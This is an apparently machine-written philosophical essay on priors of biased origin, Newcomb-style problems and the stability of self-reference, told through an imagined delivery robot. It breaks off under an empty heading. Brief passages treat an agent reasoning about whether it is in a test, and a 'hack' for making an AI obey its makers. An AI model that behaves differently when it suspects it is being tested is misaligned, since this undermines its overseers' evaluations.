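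The programmer could have made the coin-toss robot in the same way, with a prior in which the later coin has a 1/2 chance of heads conditional on a record that a toss chose the robot's beliefs. The robot would start at 2/3, read the file and move to 1/2 without any further principle. So a maker can build in the correction for any arbitrary influence she foresees. A robot whose maker didn't do this can ask her what to believe, but its prior may not lead it to accept her answer.

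Wei Dai complained that Hanson had defined pre-rationality without explaining how to become pre-rational. Someone in the discussion, evidently Hanson, replied that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask, and that he was trying to add one constraint to a growing list. Demski compares the situation to the *Nash equilibrium* in game theory, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash defined it without showing how players would reach one, and later work suggested that reaching one is often very difficult. Demski concludes that it is too early to demand a complete method for becoming pre-rational, but that a lasting failure to find one would count against the pre-rationality condition.

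### Starting from the mind one has

Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) approaches biased origins differently, starting from the problem that every belief seems to need a justification, which needs another in turn. Evidence alone can't end the series, because what it supports depends on the prior. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker chose the proportion of red at random, with every proportion equally likely, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, the probability is 7/11.

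Some priors are so bad that experience makes them worse. Yudkowsky imagines minds that expect whatever has happened most often to be the least likely to happen again. Their method fails constantly, and they take each failure as evidence that it will work next time.

He concludes that an agent can only examine its mind with the mind it has. He sees a reason to doubt his own brain, because natural selection adapted it to life on the savanna and not to mathematics. He also sees some reason to trust it, because selection would have quickly eliminated brains that drew the opposite lessons from experience. He accepts that this argument is circular, since it uses his brain to assess his brain. But he distinguishes it from a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet is true" and then gives a false mass for the helium atom, because there is a plausible causal story about how evolved brains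 came to match the world and no such story for the sheet.

Demski contrasts Hanson's view with Yudkowsky's. As he reads Yudkowsky, an agent shouldn't give up its prior merely because it finds bias in the process that produced it, since no chain of unbiased steps could justify any prior completely. The two views are closer than this contrast suggests. Yudkowsky tells an agent to change any principle that fails its own examination, and his example of a trustworthy origin is selection acting on a whole species, a kind of influence that Hanson also allows a prior to keep.

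Yudkowsky's advice to the robot is to read the file and question the 2/3 using everything else it believes. The result depends on those other beliefs. If the robot also believes that coins are nearly symmetrical discs and that tossed discs land either way about equally often, it will see that 2/3 conflicts with these beliefs and move towards 1/2. If the programmer built all its beliefs about coins around 2/3, the robot will find no conflict and keep them. The main advantage of Hanson's condition is that a robot built this way would still violate it. But Yudkowsky's method needs no pre-prior, and the robot can use it immediately.

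### Irrelevant influences

Philosophers have discussed similar cases without using formal priors. Their standard example is G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The thought that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford disturbed Cohen.

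Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The programmer's toss fits this definition. But such influences are so common that if they always undermined belief, almost no belief would survive. Vavova therefore distinguishes influences that are irrelevant from those that are a problem, and argues that learning of an influence matters to a person when doing so gives them evidence of error.

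Ronald Dworkin denied that the origin of a belief matters at all. He argued that a person with good reasons for a belief still has them after learning about her upbringing, and can consider herself lucky to have been raised to see them. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence about themselves. If you learn that someone hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, although the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

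Dworkin's defence does little to help the robot, which has no reasons for assigning 2/3 apart from the prior itself. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the causes of a belief from its grounds. In his example, he believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. That memory both causes and justifies his belief, whereas the toss only caused the robot's belief.

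As Vavova reports his view, White nevertheless thinks irrelevant causes are troubling only when they come with something else, such as disagreement. On this view, the robot should pay less attention to the toss than to what other reasoners believe. If it met a tails robot with the same data and a prior of 1/3, the disagreement might give it a reason to reconsider. But if a single toss had given every robot a prior of 2/3, there would be no disagreement, although the toss would be just as arbitrary. This seems a weakness in White's view, and Vavova too argues that the problem doesn't reduce to disagreement.

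Adam Elga gives much more weight to evidence about one's own reliability. In one of his examples, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport, then learns that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen often impairs pilots' reasoning without their noticing. She should become less confident even if her calculation was correct. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) proposes that people in a dispute should estimate their chance of being right as they would have before working through the disputed question. The pilot can do this because she already had views about how altitude affects pilots before she did the calculation.

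The robot has no earlier view to return to, because its beliefs start with its prior. To follow Elga's proposal, it would need an opinion about coins that didn't depend on the toss, which is what a pre-prior is supposed to provide. Without a pre-prior, the robot can tell that its 2/3 is unreliable but not what to replace it with. If it has one, Elga's proposal and Hanson's condition have similar implications for what it should believe.

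The robot might also appeal to *permissivism*, the view that two people can respond rationally to the same evidence in different ways. If 2/3 and 1/3 are both permissible priors, the robot can admit that a toss determined which one it has and still keep it. Vavova answers that people can still get evidence that they have broken their own standards, for example through bias or poor memory. That reply works for Cohen, who may have been less careful with the arguments than he thought, but it doesn't apply to the robot, which has followed its prior perfectly. The robot's defence fails only if some standard rules out 2/3 itself, or if the toss shows that the belief is likely to be inaccurate even though it is rational, and Vavova allows for both possibilities.

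### When the doubt covers everything

Each of these arguments leaves the robot some beliefs it can rely on while it examines others, but Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism (*Warrant and Proper Function*, 1993) leaves it none. Plantinga defines naturalism as the view that there is no God or anything like God.

1. Natural selection rewards behaviour that helps an organism survive and reproduce, and is indifferent to whether its beliefs are true.
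2. So if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human minds are reliable is low, or nobody can say what it is.
3. Someone who accepts naturalism, evolution and step 2 has a reason to doubt that their own mind is reliable.
4. They therefore have a reason to doubt every belief it produces, including their belief in naturalism.

Plantinga supports step 2 with the example of an early human who wants a tiger to eat him but believes that the one he sees won't, so he runs off to find another. His strange desire and false belief together produce the right behaviour. In a later version, Plantinga considers a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true. The probability that at least three-quarters of them are true is below 10⁻⁵⁸.

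That figure holds only if the beliefs are independent, which is implausible for any mind whose beliefs come from the same senses and memory. Suppose a builder program tested thousands of robots and kept the ones that delivered their parcels, without ever checking what they believed. A robot with a wrong map might still find one address if its other errors happened to cancel out. But such a robot is very unlikely to find hundreds of addresses in unfamiliar buildings, because each new route would need a new coincidence. The tests are therefore good evidence that the surviving robots are right about doors and corridors. They provide little evidence about beliefs that never affect a delivery, such as why anyone built the robots, and Plantinga's doubt is much harder to dismiss there.

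Plantinga would object that the robot is using its memory of past deliveries to defend its memory. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity because an agent has nothing else to use. The limits on proving that one's own rules of inference are sound also suggest that no better kind of guarantee is available. Plantinga's own solution is to reject naturalism and believe in a creator who meant people to have reliable minds. The robot already believes in a maker, but it learned about her from a file that it read with the sensors and memory in question. Doubting this much doesn't give the robot a new number for the doors, because any correction it worked out would be open to the same doubt.

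## Whether a choice can control the process that produced the chooser

The programmer installed the delivery robot's code because it passed her test with the untracked parcel. When the robot later carries a real parcel that nobody is tracking, it might reason that it should deliver the parcel, because otherwise she would never have made the robot. But she made the robot months ago, so it seems to be trying to influence the past.

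*On the incoherence of pure self-creation* summarizes the philosopher Galen Strawson's conclusion that it is logically impossible for anything to control its own origin. To choose how it started out, an agent would already need some character. If an earlier version of the agent chose that character, that version needed one too. This regress either never ends or reaches a version that did not choose its character.

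The post responds to a worry in text that the AI model Claude generated about a document describing the aims of its training. The worry was that Claude's endorsement of its values might be one more product of that training. The post answers with *compatibilism*, the view that an agent can choose freely even if earlier causes fixed its choice. On this view, an agent's values can be its own if they are coherent and guide what it does, and if it endorses them on reflection. The post also gives a reason to doubt that a designer threatens an agent's autonomy more than natural selection does, which is that the agent controls neither.

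Strawson's conclusion rules out an agent causing its own origin, but it allows a weaker relation in which the agent's origin depended on how it would choose. If the robot's code handled untracked parcels differently, the programmer's test would have gone differently and she would have installed something else, even though nothing the robot does today sends a signal back to that test. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take this kind of dependence into account, and they usually debate the question using Newcomb's problem.

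### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes ("two-box") or only the opaque one ("one-box"). A predictor who has been right in 99 per cent of past cases has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

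*Causal decision theory* compares what each act would bring about. Your act can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more, so on this theory you should two-box. *Evidential decision theory* compares how much you should expect to have if you learn that you performed each act. One-boxing is evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so on this theory you should one-box.

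Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, in which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including inside an accurate predictor's model of you. In *updateless decision theory*, which goes back to Wei Dai, you follow the policy you would have picked before you observed anything. Both theories imply that you should one-box.

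The theories divide differently if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the second box if she predicts that you would take only that box on seeing it full. If you see the million there, evidential decision theory now agrees with causal decision theory that you should take both boxes, because your choice gives you no more evidence about what the second box contains. Functional and updateless decision theory still recommend leaving the $1,000. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates that an agent that always takes both boxes expects $11,000, while an agent that takes only the second box when it is full expects $990,010. Even causal and evidential agents would commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 if they could.

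Whether that settles anything depends on how one measures success. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent does better by taking both boxes, whether it sees a full box or an empty one. Agents who would leave the $1,000 do better only because they more often find a full box. Schwarz thinks the circumstances that led to a choice are generally irrelevant to which option is right.

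### A maker who creates only one-boxers

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor decides whether to create you instead of whether to give you money. Boxes A and B each contain $100, and you can take both or only Box B. A trustworthy being then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. He looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos, tried to create only those that would grow into people who take only Box B in this situation, and filed the others away. He was not especially kind, and he was a very good but imperfect predictor.

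Suppose that Prometheus judges 99 per cent of blueprints correctly and that existing is worth V dollars to you. Before he decides, the two policies compare as follows.

- Taking only Box B: 0.99 × (V + 100)
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × (V + 200)

If V is 1,000, these come to 1,089 and 12. The policy of taking only Box B is better even if V is 0, by 99 to 2, because an agent who would take both boxes is usually never created and so collects nothing. Taking both becomes the better policy only if existing is worth less than about −$99. With V at 1,000, taking only Box B is better as long as Prometheus is right a little more than 52 per cent of the time.

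After he has created you, you know that you have V whichever boxes you take. The comparison is now between $100 and $200.

| Theory | What it compares | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | V + 100 with V + 200 | Both boxes |
| Evidential | V + 100 with V + 200 | Both boxes |
| Functional | 0.99(V + 100) with 0.01(V + 200) | Only Box B |
| Updateless | 0.99(V + 100) with 0.01(V + 200) | Only Box B |

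These are the same verdicts as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but one of the usual arguments for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, no longer works. Suppose Prometheus has 1,000 blueprints of each kind and creates 990 people who take one box and 10 who take both. Among the people he creates, each one-boxer leaves with $100 and each two-boxer leaves with $200.

The sole advantage of taking just Box B is therefore a greater chance of existing, and it isn't obvious who benefits. A two-boxer whom Prometheus created by mistake has lost nothing, and a rejected blueprint never becomes anyone who could regret it. *You're in Newcomb's Box* acknowledges that some people would dislike ceasing to exist but wouldn't mind never having existed. Its author thinks the universe is better with them in it, and the calculation makes sense for someone with that preference. But someone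 who thinks never existing has no value at all, not even zero, has no number to put in the formula for the blueprints that Prometheus rejected.

It may also seem that there is nothing left to control, because Prometheus has already decided. *Controlling Constant Programs* explains how an updateless agent can nevertheless treat a settled fact as something it controls. Write the whole situation as one program with no inputs. It contains the agent's code once as the agent and again, perhaps in a different form, as the predictor. The output of such a program is fixed, but the agent may not be able to work out what it is. If Prometheus never makes mistakes, the agent can prove this about the program's output:

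- If I take only Box B, the output is V + 100.
- If I take both, the output is 0.

One of these conditionals is true only because the agent won't take the action it describes, but the agent can't tell which one until it has decided. It picks the action with the higher number, and that choice determines which output the program had all along. This reasoning can fail as the five-and-ten robot's did, so the agent needs a safeguard such as the chicken rule.

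Functional decision theory faces a related difficulty. If an agent's decision procedure outputs "Box B", then "it outputs 'both'" is mathematically false. Schwarz objects that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, and that nobody has a good account of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood and get sensible probabilities. He asks why the theory doesn't have the agent suppose something possible instead, such as being the kind of agent that takes both.

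### The act and the rule behind it

MacDermott and colleagues give a clearer way to state the disagreement, using *mechanised* causal graphs, an idea they take partly from *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph also gives every variable a second node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. For a decision D, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, which determines what the agent does after each observation. The graph therefore represents an agent's act and its rule separately, so one can ask what would follow from changing either one.

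To apply this to Prometheus, let P be his prediction, C whether he creates you, D which boxes you take and U how well things go for you. The main chain is

$$\tilde{D} \to P \to C \to D \to U$$

There are also arrows from D̃ to D, because your rule produces your act, and from C to U, because you value existing. There is no arrow or chain of arrows from D back to C. Using the definitions that MacDermott and colleagues give, the theories calculate the expected utility of an option in these ways:

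$$\text{Causal: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d),\ C=\text{created}]$$

$$\text{Evidential: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d,\ C=\text{created}]$$

$$\text{Functional: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$$

The expression *do*(D = d) means setting D from outside, which cuts every arrow leading into it. A causal agent's act then carries no information about its rule, and so none about Prometheus. An evidential agent leaves the arrows in place, so its act is evidence about its rule and about what Prometheus predicted. But it already knows that Prometheus created it, and his prediction affects its utility only by determining whether he creates it. A functional agent sets D̃ instead, and doesn't take its own creation as given. Changing D̃ changes both what Prometheus predicts and which boxes the agent takes.

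An agent can adopt this updateless approach without accepting the rest of functional decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues define updateless versions of causal and evidential decision theory, and agents following either one leave the $1,000 in the transparent problem. Functional decision theory differs from updateless causal decision theory in cases such as a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with the same code. Physically altering one agent's rule doesn't change its twin's, so the updateless causal agent defects. The functional agent cooperates because it treats both agents' choices as outputs of a single computation. Prometheus examines your actual blueprint, which physically causes his prediction, so updateless causal decision theory already recommends Box B. The delivery robot's case is less clear because it depends on what counts as the robot's rule. If the rule is the source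 text, it is an ordinary cause of both the programmer's test and the installed robot's behavior. If the rule is the copy on the robot's chip, changing that copy would not affect the test, and only functional decision theory connects the two.

The graph also shows that the calculation favouring Box B belongs to someone who can set D̃, which means giving the agent a different rule. A programmer can do this by typing different code. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an experimenter could learn the effects of different rules by assigning them to agents at random. The robot could never do either. An updateless agent chooses as though it were its own designer, although Strawson's conclusion implies that it never was.

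Schwarz accepts that an engineer should ask which decision rule would serve an agent best over its lifetime, but he doesn't think the answer shows which choice is rational. For example, if someone set out to punish functional decision theorists, a good engineer wouldn't build one. He also argues that an engineer can often get the same behaviour by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent with a strong dislike of taking both boxes would please Prometheus just as well. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* compares changing the agent's desires to fixing a weak chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is fair if the question is how to pursue a fixed aim, but it matters less to a maker, who can often choose the product's aims too.

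Not every causal decision theorist endorses two-boxing. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn defends one-boxing within causal decision theory. He uses *reflexive* models, which represent how the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause its act.

Separating the act from the rule also prevents a contradiction. An agent could have the rule "take one box exactly when the million is missing", which would falsify any prediction it could see, as the lamp falsified the robot's announcement. MacDermott and colleagues therefore propose that accurate predictions should always depend on the agent's rule and never directly on its act. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box, and this agent would take both boxes. Prometheus likewise has to predict what a person would do if he created them, which he can do even if he never creates them.

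### Evolution in place of Prometheus

*You're in Newcomb's Box* challenges readers who take only Box B. Natural selection, not a god, created them, and it favours whatever leaves more descendants. If you should act as Prometheus hoped because he would otherwise not have created you, it seems you should also try to have as many children as possible, including by cheating and violence where those would work. The author doesn't want anyone to accept this conclusion and asks readers to refute the argument.

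Several commenters reply that natural selection didn't predict anything. It preserved the genes of organisms that had already reproduced, without examining a design for you. Another commenter illustrates the objection with a predictor who fills the box according to what the person most similar to you chose. If you and that person agree 95 per cent of the time, this predictor is as good as one who is right 95 per cent of the time. But if that person is your parent, you know from your own existence that they chose to have children, so you keep the benefit whatever you choose.

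The author answers that the same reasoning would justify taking both boxes in any transparent version of Newcomb's problem. This is correct, so the certainty that you exist can't distinguish evolution from Prometheus. They differ in how each would respond to a change in you alone. Prometheus would have made a different prediction if your blueprint had contained a different rule, but your parents would still have had you, for the same reasons, if a fresh mutation had given you a different rule. The genes you share with your parents are a common cause of your rule and theirs, but neither rule determines the other. An updateless causal agent therefore has no reason to obey evolution, though it would obey Prometheus.

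One commenter makes a similar point by comparing the evolution case to the *smoking lesion* problem, in which smoking is harmless but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Most people think that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because abstaining can't remove the lesion. Refusing to have many children corresponds to smoking, and genes that make people less inclined to reproduce correspond to the lesion. Any theory that recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem can also handle the evolution case.

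Another commenter objects that a lesion produces an urge, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to your final decision. Someone who notices the urge can decide whether to act on it, knowing that this changes nothing about the lesion. Comparing genes to the lesion therefore works if genes affect only drives, and human genes seem to influence reproduction mostly in this rough way. The comparison works less well for an imaginary species whose genes fix its entire way of deciding. A further comment describes a planet where conditions have stayed the same for an enormous number of generations and only spores survive from one generation to the next. The commenter would take the argument much more seriously there.

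*Defending Functional Decision Theory* reports a harder objection from the philosopher William MacAskill, who imagines a physical process that merely correlates with people's choices, as a lesion does, and gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point functional decision theory would have to switch its advice, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference. The post replies that what matters is whether the process computes the same function as the person choosing, not whether it is an agent, and that small changes can matter, since a slight drop in a predictor's accuracy can also make two-boxing the better choice. This explains why you need not act as evolution shaped you to act, because no stage of natural selection computed what you would decide. It doesn't cover parents, who may have decided in the same way as you.

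### Makers who ask for more

A commenter called ArisKatsaris considers a case where pleasing the maker requires a much greater sacrifice. Suppose Prometheus creates only those he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. ArisKatsaris would take the million. He accepts that if Prometheus is right 99.99 per cent of the time, there will be about 10,000 people who mutilate themselves for each one who doesn't. But he already knows which kind he is, and he cares about what happens to himself.

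The policy calculation has the same form as before. Suppose that mutilation is as bad as losing $2 million, that V is $10 million and that Prometheus is right 99 per cent of the time. A policy of mutilation is worth 0.99 × $8 million, or $7.92 million, while a policy of taking the money is worth 0.01 × $11 million, or $110,000. But once Prometheus has created you, mutilating yourself leaves you $3 million worse off than taking the money. If ArisKatsaris's reply works here, it works equally well when the sacrifice is only $100, so readers who left Box A alone need some other reason to refuse mutilation.

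They could argue that they place a lower value on having existed. *You're in Newcomb's Box* recommends weighing a smaller chance of having existed against everything else you care about, and obeying without limit only if you think never existing would be infinitely bad. With these figures, mutilation stops being the better policy when V falls below about $2.03 million. An updateless agent's obedience has a limit that depends on how much it wants to have existed, so a maker who could also set that desire could demand almost anything.

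According to the post, the argument suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for making an AI want to fulfil its creators' intentions. The hack would work equally well for creators with terrible intentions. It also requires the maker to predict the agent's behavior, which isn't always possible. If the maker's guesses are no better than chance, both policies give the agent the same probability of existing, so the agent has no reason to make any sacrifice.

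In Schwarz's *Procreation* case, the parent is the predictor. You are deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make your life miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's recommendation were to have no children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory, you should have children. A causal decision theorist with the same father would stay childless and have a much better life.

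For this case, *Defending Functional Decision Theory* assigns a value of $1,000,000 to a life without children and $100,000 to a life with them. It assumes a 0.99 probability that your father chose the same way as you.

| | Have children | Don't have children |
|---|---|---|
| Functional decision theory | 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 |
| Causal decision theory | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

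The post argues that the two agents face different problems. The father follows functional decision theory in both cases, so only the agent that follows functional decision theory has an existence that depends on the theory it uses. The post proposes a fairer version, *Procreation\**, in which the father followed whatever decision procedure his child follows. Causal decision theorists would then almost never be born, and the post concludes that functional decision theory wins.

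The revised version makes the comparison fair, but it is again unclear who benefits. A commenter objects, "you already exist!", and argues that the conclusion requires caring about how many possible versions of the world contain you. Everyone alive to consider the problem does better without children. Functional decision theory does better only if children who were never born count as scoring zero. Replying to comments on his own post, Schwarz says he doesn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which the theory's followers do better in Procreation.

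Another commenter finds a regress in the case. If your father had children only to secure his own existence, his father must have faced the same choice, and so on back to a first ancestor whose birth didn't depend on this reasoning. That ancestor would have had no reason to make himself miserable by having children, so he would have stayed childless and no one after him would exist. Schwarz answers that he never meant the father's choice to match yours with certainty. That removes the contradiction, since an occasional ancestor may have had children for other reasons. But it also means that the case can't describe a line of people who all had children for the sake of having been born.

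### How far back a choice can reach

Soares has suggested that an agent's decision procedure can affect past events only if they happened after something first ran the procedure. A predictor that reasons correctly about what the procedure will output counts as running it. Soares also distinguishes the procedure from the whole person. A predictor might be able to tell that you will take one box, but not what you would draw on a blank sheet of paper. In that case the simple procedure that chose the box had some influence over the past, but your memories, moods and artistic habits had none.

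This limit gives sensible answers about the delivery robot. The programmer decided to install its code after a test that ran the code, so the robot's way of choosing influenced that decision. She decided to build a delivery robot before anything had run the code. She also chose which two programs to write before then, unless she worked out in her head how each would behave. Her coin toss might have come after the test, but it didn't depend on the result, so meeting the limit is necessary for control but not sufficient. Similarly, your procedure affects whether Prometheus built you, but not his existence, his tastes or the blueprints he had to choose from.

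The remaining influence is ordinary causation by an earlier run of the robot's program. During the test, the simulated robot delivered a simulated parcel, and this caused the programmer to install the code. Strawson's conclusion still holds, since that earlier run had a maker too.

Even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to deliver the parcel if it can't tell whether it is in the test, because delivering a simulated parcel may cause the programmer to install the code. This reason applies only to a robot that cares about what happens after the test. If a simulated robot cares only about itself, and the programmer will switch it off when the test ends, it gains nothing from having its code installed in a machine.

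The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more willing to speak of controlling distant events. In his main example, two copies of a deterministic program run in rooms far apart, with exactly the same inputs. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, so each can choose what appears on the other's whiteboard without sending a signal. Carlsmith extends this to the past. If an old copy of your program and its inputs already determined what you would do today, then your choice today settles what that copy was going to output. The choice doesn't change the past, because what it settles was true all along.

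Soares would say that the shared procedure controls both copies and that neither copy controls the other. Carlsmith finds this description coherent too, and suspects that the disagreement is partly about how best to use words. A choice that determines events light-years away still seems extraordinary to him, because he identifies with his whole self and not only with the procedure. When the copies are exact, their disagreement hardly affects what either would do.

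The limit is harder to apply when the copies aren't exact, because it requires a fact about which systems run the same procedure. MacAskill questions whether there is such a fact, using the example of a foreign calculator that adds a minus sign to every number an ordinary calculator would show without one, and omits it from the rest. The two devices compute different things if the minus sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers. He concludes that there is no deeper fact about which algorithm a physical process carries out, so what functional decision theory recommends depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

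*Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that the foreign calculator still has to work out the ordinary answer before it reverses the sign, so the two share part of a computation. A commenter points out that the ordinary calculator could equally be said to work out the foreign answer and remove the sign. This ambiguity hardly matters for the programmer's test, since she ran the same text on the same kind of machine, but it matters a great deal for a father's decision, or for a programmer who had only a rough idea of how her robot would behave.

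### Observing one's existence and controlling it

Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* give a more exact way to ask what an agent controls. They add a first-person point of view to a set of possible worlds, without assuming that there is only one correct way to divide a world into agent and environment (*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*). *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair of option and environment. A frame can be drawn as a grid, with a row for each option and a column for each environment.

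An agent can *ensure* a fact if some row contains only worlds in which the fact holds. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* calls a fact *controllable* if the agent can both ensure and prevent it. A fact is *observable* if the agent can make any choice conditional on it, meaning that for any two options, the agent also has an option that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't.

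These definitions imply that no fact can be both controllable and observable, provided at least one environment is possible. Suppose the agent could both control and observe whether a door is open. Because it controls the door's state, it has one option that ensures the door is open and another that ensures it is closed. Because it observes the door's state, it can also follow the policy "if the door is open, take the option that ensures it is closed, and if it is closed, take the option that ensures it is open". Under this policy, the door would be open if and only if it is closed, which is impossible in any environment. This is a diagonal argument, like the one about the lamp.

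For Prometheus, there are two natural ways to draw the frame. In one, the rows are the rules that a blueprint might contain.

| | Prometheus judges correctly | Prometheus makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: take only Box B | Created, $100 | Never created |
| Rule: take both | Never created | Created, $200 |

If Prometheus never made mistakes, the table would have only the left-hand column, and the agent could control whether he created it. With both columns, neither rule guarantees that he creates it, so existence isn't strictly controllable, although the choice of rule greatly affects its probability. Existence isn't observable in either case, because a policy of "take both if I exist, and otherwise only Box B" has no consistent entry in the left-hand column. If the agent existed there, the entry would have to match the one for taking both, in which Prometheus never created it. If the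 agent didn't exist, the entry would have to match the one for taking only Box B, in which he did create it.

In the other frame, the rows are the acts open to a person who already exists. Every world in the grid contains that person, so their existence is trivially observable and none of the acts can prevent it. A causal decision theorist uses this frame, and an updateless decision theorist uses the frame with the blueprints. The mathematics rules out combining the two by treating one's existence both as a known fact to plan around and as something one's choice controls, but it doesn't determine which is right.

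*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) builds part of this into its definition of observation. An agent observes an event only if two conditions hold:

- The agent's choice is independent of whether the event happens.
- If the event doesn't happen, the agent's choice is independent of everything it cares about.

By this definition, an agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem doesn't observe what is in the box, because the contents depend on its choice. For the same reason, the person Prometheus made doesn't observe their own existence if they are choosing a rule. This is surprising, since the agent can see the money and the person can think about their own creation. But "observe" here applies only to information that an agent can act on without its response having helped to determine what it saw.

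## Practical humility and whether it makes self-reference stable

However much the delivery robot can control, it makes its choices with a mind that somebody else built, and it can't first prove that this mind is sound. Practical humility means acting anyway, while allowing for gaps in its self-model and faults in how it was made. But a robot that doubts itself can also doubt its own humility, and might reason its way out of being humble.

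An attitude is *stable* if an agent that uses it to reason about itself would keep it. A way of forming beliefs is stable if the agent doesn't expect any available alternative to be more accurate, and a habit of action is stable if the agent doesn't expect any available alternative to bring more utility. A stable attitude can become unstable as the agent learns more.

### Why a method has to recommend itself

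The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), applied such a test to inductive methods. An inductive method C is a rule that gives a degree of belief in every hypothesis for every body of evidence e. It therefore also gives estimates of quantities, including the accuracy A of any method. C *recommends itself* if, for every rival method C′,

$$E_C[A(C) \mid e] \;\geq\; E_C[A(C') \mid e]$$

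Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. Trusting a method means accepting its estimates, so if you trust one that estimates a rival to be more accurate, you should switch to the rival. Lewis compares such a method to a consumer magazine that rates a competing magazine a best buy and itself unacceptable. He concludes that immodesty is "a necessary condition for stable trust".

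A method's endorsement of itself isn't sufficient reason to trust it. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

The robot's belief about a door shows how easy the test can be. If the robot gives "unlocked" a probability of p, the squared error it expects from holding some probability q is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

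This is smallest when q = p, so the robot expects the least error from whatever probability it already holds, including either the 2/3 or the 1/3 that the programmer's coin toss chose between. The result depends on the measure of error. If the robot uses the plain distance between its probability and the truth, a belief of 2/3 gives it a reason to switch to certainty that the door is unlocked, because that lowers its expected error from 4/9 to 1/3.

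Lewis worked through a harder case, the λ-methods of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. If the robot has tried s doors and found u of them unlocked, a λ-method adds λ imaginary doors, half of them unlocked, and gives the next door a probability of

$$\frac{u + \lambda/2}{s + \lambda}$$

A larger λ makes the robot slower to learn. Carnap's measure of accuracy covers all the samples of a certain size that the robot might have drawn, not only the one it has. A λ-method may therefore estimate that another would do better. Lewis proved that on any evidence exactly one λ-method recommends itself. *Lewis on immodest inductive models*, a reply from 1972, treats this as an important solution to the problem of choosing a method, "if correct". Lewis himself didn't accept the solution. After the robot has tried a single door and found it unlocked, the method that recommends itself has λ = 0, which makes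 the robot certain that the next door is unlocked too. He kept the requirement that a method recommend itself and preferred to reject Carnap's measure.

The test is compatible with humility because it compares a method only with its rivals. A robot that gives a door a probability of 1/2 expects a squared error of 0.25. It would expect a smaller error if it held any other belief, but given the belief it has, it expects 1/2 to do better than any other probability. So Lewis's argument rules out staying with a method while estimating that an available rival is better, but it allows an agent to expect to be wrong often.

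### Checks that need further checks

An agent can apply Lewis's test only to rivals it has thought of, and finding rivals takes time. If the robot spends an hour each night planning routes, it could use part of that hour to look for a faster planner, but then it needs a rule for dividing the hour. It could test that rule against other rules, then test the testing procedure, and so on. Giving each level half the time of the level below would keep the total finite, but every level needs at least one processor step. The series therefore has to stop, and the robot uses the last procedure without having tested it.

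A successful search doesn't remove the problem. If the robot spends ten hours finding a planner that saves half an hour a night, it recovers the time in 20 nights. But before the search, it had only an estimate of its chances of success, and that estimate also came from some procedure.

The robot could instead have its top procedure examine itself. The regress then becomes a loop, but the fortune-teller's regress does too. In either case, the robot relies on something it has not checked independently.

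One strict kind of humility fails. A robot that refuses to use any method until it has checked the method will never deliver a parcel, and by its own standard it can't use the rule that requires this refusal. A robot can instead treat its top procedure as its least tested part, use it, and examine it when there is time and some sign of trouble. The regress gives the robot no reason to drop this milder rule, though nothing guarantees that the top procedure is any good.

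### The unmarked clock

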